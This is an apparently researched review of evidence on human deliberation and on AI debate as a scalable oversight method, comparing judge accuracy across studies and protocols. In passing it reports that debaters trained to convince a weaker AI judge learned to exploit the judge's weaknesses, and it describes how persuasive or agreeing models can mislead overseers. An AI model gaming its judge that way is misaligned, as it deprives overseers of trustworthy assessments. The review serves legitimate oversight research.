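In April 1994, 301 people from across Britain spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime at the first Deliberative Poll. In *Considered Opinions* (2002), Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell compare the participants' answers at the end of the weekend with those they had given some weeks earlier. The participants came from a random sample of 869 and closely resembled those who did not attend, although they knew slightly more about law and politics.

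| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe | 50% | 80% |
| Knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community put together | 20% | 58% |
| Agreed that prison makes people more likely to become hardened criminals (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.48 |
| Wanted to send more offenders to prison (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.19 |
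| Thought it better to risk convicting the innocent than to let the guilty go free (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 2.16 |
| Thought death the most appropriate penalty for some crimes (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.79 |

The average answer changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 questions of opinion. Participants left less keen on prison and more protective of defendants' rights, although large majorities still wanted to bring back the death penalty. The averages also hide many individual changes. Overall support for the death penalty appeared unchanged, but 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time.

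The participants learned about the subject they had discussed and little else. The share of correct answers rose from 53% to 71% on four questions about the legal system but stayed at about 50% on three questions about British politics in general.

Luskin and colleagues also asked participants about values, such as whether people should always obey the law and whether they should fend for themselves. They expected those answers to change little, so they asked the questions only once, before the event. The best-known demonstration that deliberation changes opinions therefore can't show whether it changed anyone's values.

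The closest substitute is the choice between convicting some innocent people and letting some guilty people go free. No fact determines how many guilty people should escape to spare one innocent person. On this question, 22% of participants switched sides, and the average moved towards protecting the innocent. Luskin and colleagues think new information may not fully explain the shift. Experts who defended the rights of suspects had asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused, which many had perhaps rarely done.

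Gaining a new perspective counts as an improvement by Fishkin's standard of informed judgement. A sceptic can reply that an expert who asked the same people to imagine living next door to an acquitted burglar might have changed their minds back. The poll had no second version with different speakers to test this.

### Were they learning or conforming?

The organisers randomly assigned participants to 20 small groups. Luskin and colleagues combined the opinion questions into five topics, giving 100 combinations of group and topic. If members were following their group, groups that started out tougher or more lenient than average should have moved further in the same direction. This happened in 51 of the 100 combinations, about as often as it would by chance. Opinions within the group became more alike in only 53.

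All 20 groups moved towards giving more weight to the social causes of crime, and all 20 moved away from giving the police more powers. If each group had been following its own early majority, the groups would have moved in different directions. Something common to all of them must have caused the shifts, and they shared the briefing booklet, the expert panels and the new facts. A biased booklet would have had the same effect, though, so the pattern is evidence against conformity but doesn't show that the participants were right to change their views.

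A statistical model provides a second test. On four of the five topics, people who knew more at the end had moved further in the direction of the whole sample. Someone who answered all seven knowledge questions correctly had moved between 7% and 11% of the scale further than someone who answered none. Being in the group with the highest starting average rather than the lowest shifted a member's position by only about 4% of the scale. Luskin and colleagues conclude that learning mattered more than the group.

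That conclusion depends on an uneven comparison, because nearly everybody answers some questions correctly, so the gap between all and none is wider than most real gaps. By the same model, a person with five correct answers had moved only about 2.5% of the scale further than a person with three, which is less than the largest pull from a group. Final knowledge is also an imperfect measure of learning, because it includes what people knew before they came. Luskin and colleagues use it because people who already knew the answers had no room to show a gain. The influences of learning and of the group both look small, and the model leaves most of the variation between individuals unexplained.

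Later polls support the broad pattern of learning and change. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, Fishkin counted significant changes on 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes in nine national polls. The Manchester poll had no control group, but an American one in 1996 had two, and most of its significant changes held up when compared with them. Eight regional polls on electricity in the United States gave broadly the same results with different speakers and participants, so a few charismatic people probably didn't cause them.

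Whether learning causes the change is more disputed. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Sanders on Deliberative Polls that found no effect of knowledge gains on opinions. It also cites an experiment in which Esterling and colleagues randomly assigned 2,793 people to discussion tables in 19 American town halls. They separated shifts that followed the ideology of the people at the table from shifts on the specific topic, and found that argument explained the changes better than ideology did. This is some of the best evidence against conformity as the explanation, although it doesn't show that the stronger arguments won.

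### Do people come to agree on what the choice is about?

As the earlier example of three judges showed, majority votes can't go round in a circle when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line of options. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation brings preferences closer to this pattern. Their score is

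*S* = *m*/*n*

where *n* is the number of people and *m* is the largest number whose rankings fit the same line.

Suppose 100 judges rank three options for the AI assistant: keep the secret, urge the man to tell his wife, or tell her directly. If "urge" is in the middle of the line, a ranking fits unless it puts "urge" last, because a judge who prefers both ends to the middle has two peaks. If 20 judges put "urge" last, 30 put "tell" last and 50 put "keep" last, the line that fits the most judges has "urge" in the middle, and *S* is 0.80. With three options and no ties, *S* can't fall below two thirds, because at least one option is last for no more than a third of the judges.

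Suppose that after a debate half the judges rank keeping the secret first, half rank telling the wife first, and all rank "urge" second. *S* rises to 1, although their disagreement is about as sharp as it could be. The judges agree on what the dispute is about, which is one form of the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend.

List and colleagues calculated *S* before and after deliberation for 13 issues from nine Deliberative Polls. They sorted the issues by how much public attention each had received. For ten of the issues, they could also compare participants who knew more at the end of the weekend with those who knew less.

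| Public attention before the poll | Change in *S*, all participants | Better informed at the end | Less informed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies in Texas, tax sharing in New Haven) | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply in Texas) | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High (New Haven airport, the Australian republic, the British monarchy) | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

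The largest gain, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property tax revenue. The options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. On well-known issues, preferences were already fairly well ordered, and the average hardly changed.

Agreement on the best option fell in nine of the 13 cases. Simple conformity is therefore an unlikely explanation, because people who copy each other's choices should agree more. List and colleagues also consider whether participants merely copied rankings from politicians they trusted, but think the larger gains among well-informed people count against this. Their argument is fair but not decisive, since people who follow politics closely pick up their party's position along with the facts.

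An experiment within the New Haven poll helps show when the change happened. Half the participants discussed the airport first and tax sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. In both groups, preferences on tax sharing lined up mostly or entirely during the period when the group discussed tax sharing, so reading and thinking at home contributed little. But that period included questions to experts as well as talk among participants, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

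### Is it the information or the talk?

Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), tried to answer this with the jury that considered the Bloomfield Track, the road through the Australian rainforest. The 12 jurors visited the road on the first day, questioned witnesses on the next two, and spent the fourth discussing the evidence and writing a report. They completed surveys at the start and at the end of the third and fourth days. Their attitudes changed more during the three days of gathering information than during the day of discussion.

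The total change was large. The rankings in *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) show that seven jurors initially ranked closing the road last of five options. By the end nobody ranked it last, and three of those seven ranked it first.

Discussion may also have helped change the jurors' minds during the information days, because they held discussions then and knew that they would soon have to defend their views to each other. Goodin and Niemeyer emphasise "deliberation within", in which a person weighs the arguments privately and imagines how others see the matter. A judge in an AI debate does much the same, so their result is mildly encouraging for debates in which the judge only reads.

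On the first information day, the bus had to turn round on the steepest part of the track, and the jurors got out and stood among the trees. One juror, called Koda in the report, said afterwards that he or she "didn't really learn much new". Still, the visit convinced Koda that local access was not a good enough reason to compromise "the area's intrinsic values". Koda had ranked closing the road third and ended by ranking it first. By Koda's own account, the juror came to give a value more weight, and an experience prompted this more than any fact or argument. People's accounts of why they changed their minds aren't always reliable, but a test of knowledge would not have detected this change.

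Thompson and colleagues ran a stricter version of the design with three citizens' juries (47 jurors in total) on wind farms in Scotland. They surveyed the jurors four times to separate the effects of the evidence, a break of two or three weeks, and the discussion. The table gives average support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12.

| Jury | Start | After the evidence | After the break | After the discussion |
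|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream, with no wind farm nearby | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh, with one proposed | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy, with one already operating | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Overall, the evidence again changed opinions more than the discussion did. But the Helensburgh and Aberfeldy juries heard the same five witnesses, and opinion fell by seven points in one and one point in the other. The jurors in Helensburgh may have had more at stake, or they may have reacted to each other during the breaks. In either case, the same evidence did not produce a single result that a researcher could call "the informed view". With 14 to 18 people on each jury, chance differences between the members could also explain part of the gap.

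Other evidence suggests that discussion plays a larger role. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2011 Irish citizens' forum in which a control group received the same information packs as the participants but had no discussion. The control group's opinions changed less.

### Experiments with good and bad moral arguments

Citizens' forums expose people to facts, arguments, experiences and other participants together. Psychologists can isolate the effect of a single moral argument, and a few have varied the argument's quality.

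Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, used a story about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Most readers condemn this but struggle to say what harm it does. Some participants then read a weak argument that the act was acceptable because it added to the amount of love in the world. Others read a stronger argument that people feel disgust at incest because inbreeding once harmed their ancestors' children, and that this disgust gives no reason to condemn a case in which no child can result. Participants who had to wait two minutes before answering judged the act more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak one. The quality of the argument made no clear difference among those who could answer at once.

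Learning and conformity don't easily explain this result. Nobody else was in the room to conform to, and both arguments supported the same conclusion, so people who only followed the conclusion would have moved equally with either one. The reason itself mattered, but only when people had time to consider it. However, the strong argument contains a factual claim about where disgust comes from, and that information may account for part of its advantage. The researchers also decided which argument was strong. People may be unusually open to argument about a case for which they have no good reasons of their own.

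In a more ordinary situation, arguments did much less. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, had people decide what to do in moral dilemmas, read reasons for and against their choice, and decide again. The great majority kept their first decision. They also rated reasons on their own side as better, which is the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about in 2018. Keeping the same decision isn't a failure in itself, since a person should keep a well-founded view after hearing weak objections. The biased ratings are more worrying, because they suggest that people judged the reasons by whether they supported a decision already made.

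Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 university philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. In campus restaurant receipts, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

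This study provides some of the best evidence that teaching about a moral question can change both a value judgement and behaviour, because the researchers assigned the topics and didn't rely only on students' self-reports. However, they couldn't tell which part of the teaching was responsible. The article may have persuaded students, the video may have shocked them, or they may have noticed classmates ordering salad.

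Groups can also settle moral disagreements without anyone winning the argument. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas and colleagues (2019) asked live audiences in two countries (3,288 people in the first study and 986 in the second) to rate how acceptable controversial acts were. Participants then discussed their ratings in groups of three and tried to agree on a common one. Groups that succeeded often included one member who was confident in a moderate view and others who held extreme views with little confidence. The confident moderates, or "confident grays", had the most influence on the group's rating, and the researchers think they acted as mediators.

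A rating that three people can all accept may be a useful compromise, but it is weak evidence of how well they reasoned, and nobody could check whether the confident members deserved their influence. An AI debate also has no role for such a mediator, because its two speakers defend opposite answers and the judge usually has to pick one.

### When discussion makes a group more extreme

In group polarisation, a group that leans one way before a discussion leans further that way afterwards. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied this in *Deliberating about Dollars* with more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Each person first judged alone how severely to punish a company that had harmed someone. The participants then formed more than 500 mock juries and tried to agree on a verdict.

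When jurors used a rating scale, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower, but when they set an amount of money, discussion mostly raised it. The jury's award was systematically higher than the median of the amounts its members had first chosen, and in 27% of juries it was at least as high as the highest of those amounts. Discussion also made awards for the same case less predictable.

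Conformity can explain why groups move further in the direction they already lean, but it doesn't so easily explain why their awards rise whichever way they lean. Schkade and colleagues attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry": it is easier to argue for a larger award, because a juror can always say that a rich company won't notice a small one. If so, jurors were responding to arguments, as they should in deliberation, but the side with the easier arguments gained an advantage unrelated to what the company deserved. The same could happen in AI debate on any value question where one answer is easier to defend in a few hundred words. More capable debaters wouldn't remove the problem and might make it worse.

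The Manchester groups showed no such general drift to extremes. They had trained moderators, balanced briefings and experts from several sides, and above all they didn't have to agree on anything. The mock juries had none of this help and had to reach a joint verdict. Kaplan and Miller found that preferences shift most when a group must be unanimous on a question of judgement, which also suggests that having to agree contributes to the drift. No experiment has varied all these features separately, so it is unclear which of them prevents it.

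### Rating arguments on both sides

Someone who reasons well about a value question should be able to recognise a good argument for the other side and a bad one for their own. Georg Lind, a German psychologist, built the Moral Competence Test to measure this ability. It presents two stories, one in which workers break into an office to find evidence that their managers have been spying on them, and one in which a doctor helps a terminally ill patient die. People give their opinion of each decision, then rate six arguments for it and six against it from −4 to 4.

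The six arguments on each side represent six levels of moral reasoning, which Lind took from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. They range from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The result, called the C-score, compares how much a person's ratings depend on the level of the argument with how much they vary in total:

C = 100 × (variation explained by the level of the argument) / (total variation)

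Researchers measure variation as the sum of squared distances from the person's average rating. A reduced version with four arguments about the heart medication illustrates this. In it, both judges want the assistant to keep the secret.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument for keeping the secret | 3 | 3 |
| Weak argument for keeping the secret | −1 | 1 |
| Strong argument for telling the wife | 1 | −1 |
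| Weak argument for telling the wife | −3 | −3 |

Each judge's average rating is 0, and the total variation is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9, or 20. Judge A gives strong arguments an average of 2 and weak ones −2, so quality explains 4 × 2², or 16, of the 20, and the score is 80. Judge B gives strong arguments an average of 1 and weak ones −1, so quality explains 4 of the 20, and the score is 20. Judge B mostly rates arguments by which side they support, like the participants in the study by Stanley and colleagues.

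The score distinguishes conformity from better reasoning more clearly than a survey of opinions does. Suppose Judge B learns that most judges would tell the wife, switches sides, and now rates the arguments for telling her 3 and 1 and the arguments for secrecy −1 and −3. Judge B's verdict has reversed, but the score is still 20. If a debate taught Judge B to see the merit in the losing side's best argument, the score would rise even if the verdict stayed the same. Learning a fact could also leave the score unchanged, since a person can be both well informed and partisan.

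The weakness is that someone has to decide in advance which arguments are good. Kohlberg ranked appeals to universal principles highest, and critics such as Carol Gilligan objected that this undervalues care for particular people. A judge who thinks first of what the husband and wife owe each other could lose points for a reasonable moral outlook. For a new question about AI assistants, researchers would themselves have to grade the arguments, and people who disagree about the verdict may also disagree about the grades.

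The formula also doesn't distinguish a preference for strong arguments from a preference for weak ones. A judge who gave every weak argument 2 and every strong one −2 would score a perfect 100, because quality explains all the variation. Lind can answer that people generally prefer the higher levels, so few would rate this way. An AI judge might not share that preference, so researchers who test one should look at the ratings as well as the score.

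## Does AI debate lead judges to the right answer when there is one?

On factual questions, AI debate usually makes human judges somewhat more accurate, while its effect on AI judges varies from model to model. In the two main recent experiments with people, judges corrected their mistakes at about the same rate with debate as with a single AI adviser. Debate did better because far fewer people gave up answers they already had right.

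### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In the early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) had debaters quote from science fiction stories hidden from the judge. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were AIs, and human judges were right up to 88% of the time. A debater in these experiments could expose a lie by quoting the sentence that contradicted it, much as Alice could reveal a pixel in the game about the cat.

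Kenton and colleagues (2024) also gave AI judges questions in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, the results were mixed. This is discouraging for value questions. In the case of the man with the heart medication, debaters could tell the judge about the drug's risks, but neither has a text that settles whether the assistant should keep his secret.

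### Judges who already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong beliefs about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges rated claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Over three rounds, they questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, then rated the claim again. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has long been superseded, played both roles and could cite scientific sources. The study ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

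| Share of correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The 15.2% improvement that the paper's abstract reports for mainstream judges is debate's lead over consultancy in percentage points (71.1% accuracy against 55.9%). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges only because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the lead was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

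The two groups also started out almost equally accurate. The claims were evidently so detailed that people's general attitude to the pandemic had little effect on how they judged them, so the experiment was a weaker test of strong beliefs than it sounds. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges on climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was presumably 4.

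Rahman and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Saying "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy.

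In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments on subjects that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each of ten topics, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that a European fusion experiment had set a record for sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never started a reaction. The false statement fitted a false general belief, here that nobody had achieved controlled fusion on Earth. About half the judges held such a belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, using at most 100 words per turn. Each person judged only one topic, so nobody could improve with practice.

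The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, and the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate comes from 92 of them. Another 80 people questioned a consultant, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judges who held the false general belief gained most from debate, rising from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. These groups were too small for either gain to be statistically significant alone. The overall 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing either, because 92 people tossing coins would quite often do as well. Stronger evidence comes from which judges changed their minds.

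Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy slipped. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. A rise in a judge's reported confidence after an argument is therefore very little evidence that their judgment improved. Confidence was still somewhat informative among judges who had read a debate. Those who put theirs at 75 or higher were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group.

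A further experiment tested whether the benefit extends beyond the statement under debate. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s and then answer a question about a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000. Accuracy on the second question was 58.4% among 89 judges. This is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit transfers. They may be right, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with no effect. The design is more valuable than the result because it resembles the test that reflective equilibrium calls for, in which a judge's answers to related cases should change along with the verdict.

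### Corrections and corruptions

The net change in how many judges are right is the number of corrections, where a judge moves from a wrong answer to the right one, minus the number of corruptions, where a judge moves from the right answer to a wrong one. If 20 judges in 100 are corrected and 20 are corrupted, accuracy stays the same even though 40 people changed their minds. Both studies reported enough detail to count corrections and corruptions separately.

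| | Judges who started wrong and ended right | Judges who started right and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

(In the rows for Rahman and colleagues, the table counts sessions, since each person judged several claims.)

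Debate did not correct a larger share of mistakes than consultancy in either study. Its only advantage was that it at least halved the rate of corruption (right-hand column). The second debater seems mainly to protect judges who were already right and might otherwise have given in to a persuasive adviser.

In the later study, 35% of the judges who were wrong before the debates switched answers afterwards, compared with 11% of those who were right. This difference is evidence against the sceptical reading that the debates merely confused judges into guessing again. Guessing again would also have improved their accuracy, because they began below 50%, but it would have made right and wrong judges switch at similar rates.

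How much this protection helps depends on how often the consultant misleads. In the COVID-19 sessions, judges reached the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood. If judges had responded the same way to a consultant who was right more often, consultancy would have matched debate's 70.1% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and surpassed it above that. Supporters of debate can reply that scalable oversight is meant for cases where nobody knows how reliable the consultant is, so limiting the damage from a bad one justifies some loss of accuracy with a good one. That is a sound argument for debate as a safeguard, but a weaker one for using debate whenever someone wants advice.

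The protection isn't complete either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric can move human judges towards either side, whether or not that side is right.

This counting requires ground truth. Suppose 92 judges read a debate about the man's secret, and 19 switch their answer from telling his wife to keeping the secret, while four switch the other way (the same numbers as in the last row of the table). If keeping the secret is the better answer, the debate corrected 19 judges and corrupted four, but if telling her is better, it did the reverse. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their study for this reason. They write that a debate might shift people's views on such questions, but the shift "would not necessarily indicate improved judgment quality". They plan a separate study with other measures.

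### Should several judges vote or discuss?

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might reduce the effect of individual bias. Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion. For voting, they reused the judgments of 216 people who had already judged debates alone, sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority. For discussion, they put two to four people in an online chat room for three to ten minutes after the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. In a third arrangement, one person discussed the debate with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements.

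| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The two voting methods produced the largest gains, and the only statistically significant ones in this comparison. Their lead over discussion is smaller than it looks, because the voting groups started about nine points lower than the people who discussed, and ordinary majority voting finished at 62.5%, close to discussion's 62.2%. Voting was also scored by group and discussion by person, so the figures are not directly comparable.

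The last column shows that talking to other people had almost no effect on accuracy. Of 127 participants, six went from wrong to right during the discussion and seven went from right to wrong. Discussion also took extra time, so voting is the better choice even if the two are equally accurate.

By Condorcet's jury theorem, voting helps only when individual judges are right more often than not. For three independent judges, the majority is right with probability

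*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

At *p* = 0.58, the formula gives 0.62, a gain of about four percentage points. At *p* = 0.41, roughly the judges' accuracy before the debate, it gives 0.37, so voting makes the group less accurate than its individual members. Real judges are not fully independent, because a misleading debate misleads many of them at once, so the formula is only a guide.

### AI judges gain less, and copies of one model follow the majority

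Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned most of the answers in training, so the debates could add little. Gemma, a much smaller model, was fairly accurate before the debates but fell to about chance after them.

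To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to adopt a true or a false general belief about each topic. Results again depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate when it had the false belief, falling from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the model to answer from its assigned point of view but change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. A model may follow one half of that instruction more closely than the other, so these figures partly measure how the model role-plays.

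Rahman and colleagues had found more encouraging results with role-playing judges. When they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false beliefs in their experiment may have overridden more of what the models knew. Together, the two studies give no general reason to expect an AI judge to benefit from debate just because people do.

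Panels of AI judges showed signs of conformity. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate freely, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges may have been responding to reasons, since each heard two other judges argue for the other side. But if reasons were deciding the matter, minority judges who were right according to the answer key should have held out more often than those who were wrong, and there is no sign that they did. In the three-judge panels, 26% of the right ones gave in, compared with 18% of the wrong ones, though this difference may be chance. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 17% and 9%.

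When seven judges came from several different models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, only 11% of minority judges who were right switched to the majority's answer, compared with 28% of those who were wrong. These panels also gave each judge a different age, background and so on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of assigning different roles. Requiring consensus did the most harm, lowering accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% among three-judge panels in which most judges held the true general belief.

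### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when debate works. Its judges could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so no text was hidden from them. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic then said whether it agreed, and it could answer honestly because it was not assigned a side. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

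The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models:

- Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge
- Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge
- Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge

It made no measurable difference for two other pairs, both using smaller open models. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those listed.

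According to Elasky and colleagues, two conditions separate the successful pairs from the unsuccessful ones. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony, and they verified much less once a critic had spoken. The explanation is plausible, but both unsuccessful pairs failed both conditions, and five pairs are too few to show which condition matters or whether the successful models were simply more capable.

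The gains again came mostly from judges accepting fewer incorrect solutions. In the successful pairs, the rate of accepting them fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For example, a critic could point to an input on which the program failed, and the judge could work through it. A single criticism achieved nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

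One concern about these results is that macro-F1 can change simply because a judge calls more answers correct. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers acknowledged this problem in the paper. They recalculated the comparison with a measure that accounts for this, and debate still performed better. The protocol also matters. When Elasky and Nakasako had both debaters propose their own answers, debate significantly reduced the accuracy of the verdict in six of eight comparisons and had no effect in the other two.

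A critic's usefulness therefore depends on whether the judge can check its claims. A judge can run a program on an input the critic suggests. If the critic says that telling the wife would betray the man's trust, the judge can check whether the assistant promised confidentiality, but no test shows how much that promise should weigh. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism works where nobody can verify the answer.

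In all these recent experiments, the debaters followed instructions and had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues' review describes two studies of such training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by having a model debate itself, which made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) rewarded debaters for convincing a weaker AI judge on mathematics problems. This also raised accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

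### Two advisers who try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the two AI systems should be opponents. They collected 620 difficult examination questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model had to keep defending its answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed. They had up to five turns, and after each one, each model either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

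| How the judge decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading both models' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Most of the 12.9-point lead over debate that the paper emphasises comes from removing the contest. In the third row, where the two models argued their cases without responding to each other, judges did nearly eight points better than in debate. Cooperation adds another five points. The lead also depended on a weak judge. When the researchers tried stronger judges with one pair of advisers, debate did better by about three points.

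A simplified version of their formula shows why the judge matters so little in disagreement resolution:

accuracy ≈ *T* + *D* × *q*

*T* is the share of questions on which the models end up agreeing on the truth, *D* is the share on which they still disagree, and *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right answer when they disagree. In debate, *T* is zero and *D* is 1, so the judge's accuracy depends only on *q*. In disagreement resolution, the models agreed at least 96% of the time. In the 607 cases Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times, so the models had almost always decided the answer already.

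Rejecting almost nothing the advisers agree on is efficient when the advisers are competent and honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but it is poor oversight when they aren't. Cooperation also didn't always improve on the better adviser. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it reached 67.6%, compared with 64.9% for the stronger model's original answers. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 56.5%, below the 64.4% the judges would have reached by accepting the stronger model's original answers. Newer versions have replaced these models.

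Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". The models nearly always agreed and the judge nearly always accepted their answer, so almost all the remaining errors were agreement traps. The judge had no way to recognise them, because two models that agree on a wrong answer sound as reasonable as two that agree on the right one. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only by looking up the answers.

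## What happens when AI systems argue about questions with no agreed answer?

When AI systems argue about value questions, the result depends heavily on which models take part, who speaks second and which answer the judge tends to favour. Their discussions can score almost as well as human ones on transcript measures, but there is little sign that arguing brings reasons and conclusions closer together. Most of this evidence comes from experiments with AI models in every role. People do change their political views after talking to AI systems, but researchers have mainly studied this in conversations with a single system.

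### Debaters who choose the side the judge will like

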